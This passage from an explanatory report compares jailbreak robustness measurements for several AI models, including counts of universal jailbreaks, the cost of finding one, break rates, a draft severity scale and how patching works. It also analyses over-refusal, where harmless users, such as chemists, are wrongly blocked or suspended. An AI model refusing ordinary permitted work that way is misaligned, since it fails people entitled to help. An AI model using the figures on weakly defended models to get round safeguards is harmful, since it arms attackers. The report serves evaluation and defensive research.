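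Even at this low rate, most refusals may be mistakes. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests arrive along with the ten million harmless ones, and the system catches 95% of the harmful ones. It then makes 950 correct refusals and 5,000 wrong ones, so only 16% of refusals are correct.

The rule that suspends an account at the third block would also suspend some innocent users because of false alarms. If harmless requests were blocked at random, about 1.4% of innocent users who made 1,000 requests would be suspended. In practice, most of those suspended would probably be people such as chemists and security researchers, whose work is close to the forbidden subjects.

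### Independent measurements

Three organisations outside the large AI companies published comparisons in the second half of 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports July tests by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. In December, Artificial Analysis introduced a Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (2026), and Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

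| | Timm and colleagues | Artificial Analysis | Gray Swan, chemical and biological misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What varied | Four models, five risk domains and 1,500 attacks | Models, and harmful or harmless requests, some in adversarial form | 54 models, with attacks in one or several turns |
| What counts as failure | One attack succeeds on more than 75% of a domain's harmful requests | The model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one | An attempt gets past the safeguards |
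| Main result | Number of universal jailbreaks and the cost of finding one | A combined score | Chance of a break in one attempt |
| Tests transfer? | Indirectly | No | Indirectly |

FAR.AI and Anthropic define failure too differently for their results to be interchangeable. An attack that worked on seven of eight requests would count as universal under FAR.AI's definition but not under Anthropic's.

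FAR.AI ran the same attacks on every model. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and experts put together the other 500:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
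| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Of the 500 expert attacks, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini, so at least 116 were universal on both, though perhaps in different domains. At least half of the attacks that were universal on Gemini were therefore also universal on Grok, but none of them were universal on the other two models. Success on one model is thus weak evidence of success on another unless one knows how well the second is defended. This is not a standard transfer test, because nobody developed the attacks on a source model. Nor can the results replace an adaptive evaluation, because Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks that adapt to the target's answers.

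The zeros also do not rule out working attacks. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, the true share of working attacks could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million would be 300,000 working attacks. The $14,000 estimate applies only to someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, states that the result does not certify safety. AI Frontiers reports a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

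The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis includes harmless requests because otherwise a model that refused everything would get the highest score. One of its five parts builds on Scale AI's *Fortress*, which pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests, but a combined score can still hide large differences. For example, if refusals counted twice as much as helpful answers, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 83.3. A model that refused 80% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would get the same score, but it would answer four times as many harmful requests.

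Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without separate safety classifiers. This reflects what an attacker can do with each, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the classifier out. But it means the index compares whole services with bare models, so a company can't use it to judge how secure an open-weight model would be behind the company's own filter.

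Gray Swan comes closest to testing transfer. It collects attacks in public competitions, where people adapt them to the models they face, and uses such attacks to test new releases. A new model's overall break rate may therefore partly reflect whether old attacks still work. But it isn't a transfer rate, because it doesn't show what share of the attacks that fooled a particular earlier model also fool the new one.

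In the tracker, GPT-6.2 Astra had a break rate of 1.4% per attempt for chemical misuse, and Gemini 4 Neon had 5.7%. These rates are not comparable with the results iAfrica reported for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model processes. Those results give the chance of at least one success within 15 attacks, and they range from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attacks were independent, these figures would correspond to about 0.16% and 17% per attack.

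Average success rates also hide differences in attackers' skill. In Gray Swan's November competition, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once, and they averaged 133 breaks each. An operator worried about skilled attackers should expect a higher success rate than the average.

The three tests have an advantage over Anthropic's figures because none comes from the developer of the leading models. However, Gray Swan has commercial ties to some of the companies it ranks. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of Gray Swan's platform. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

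### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

A success rate doesn't show how much an attacker gains. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a way to rate this in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the draft, which covers only cyber misuse. It has four ratings, each from 0 to 3:

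| Rating | 0 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools offer | The model is about as capable as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber task |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

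The first two ratings concern severity and the last two concern likelihood. Together they give an overall grade from low to critical, within limits set by capability gain. A jailbreak that works 90% of the time but offers only what a free tool already does would get 0 for capability gain. One that works 20% of the time but restores the model's full abilities could get 3, even though it would rank lower by success rate.

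Capability gain depends on the available alternatives, including other language models with weaker safeguards, so a jailbreak's rating can fall over time without anyone fixing the flaw. If another equally capable model is easy to break, a jailbreak of a well-defended model gives an attacker little extra capability and may get a low rating. The rating is therefore reasonable for deciding what to fix first, but a poor measure of how good the safeguard is. The ratings also leave out whether the same jailbreak works on other companies' models, although that would affect how many services need a fix.

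The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then. Tom's Hardware notes that the draft closely resembles a proposal Anthropic made in July.

### Patches, monitoring and withdrawal

A company that runs a model as a service can respond to an attack by retraining the classifier, suspending accounts, restricting access or taking the model offline. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but can't take back the copies already in use or make anyone install the new one. The developer also can't see attacks on those copies, and attackers can use them as source models to craft adversarial examples against similar services.

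The faster an operator blocks a jailbreak, the less attackers can get from it. If people use one 200 times a day, an operator who blocks it after three days has let through 600 answers, and one who takes 30 days has let through 6,000. The operator can't take back any of these answers, so a quick patch is more useful against repeated fraud than against a single catastrophic request.

Gilmer and colleagues explain why the defender benefits from moving second. An attack procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model always produces the same kinds of inputs, so the defender can collect examples and train on them. The defender loses this advantage if the attacker adapts to each new version of the model, because the inputs then change too.

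Patches may also be too narrow to stop reworded attacks. Timm and colleagues rewrote published attacks before testing them, because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording already, and many of the rewritten attacks still worked on Grok and Gemini. Improvements in one domain may not carry over to others. The experts found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains they found a similar or greater number on the newer model.

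Withdrawing a model stops all attacks on the service at once, along with all legitimate use. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable after an incident in mid-2026. Anthropic later redeployed it worldwide. If it had been an open-weight model, existing copies would have kept working.

Test results for an open-weight model still apply to the same weights years later, although new attacks can lower its robust accuracy. A service may become more or less secure with every update, so FAR.AI's results describe the four services as they were in mid-July 2026.
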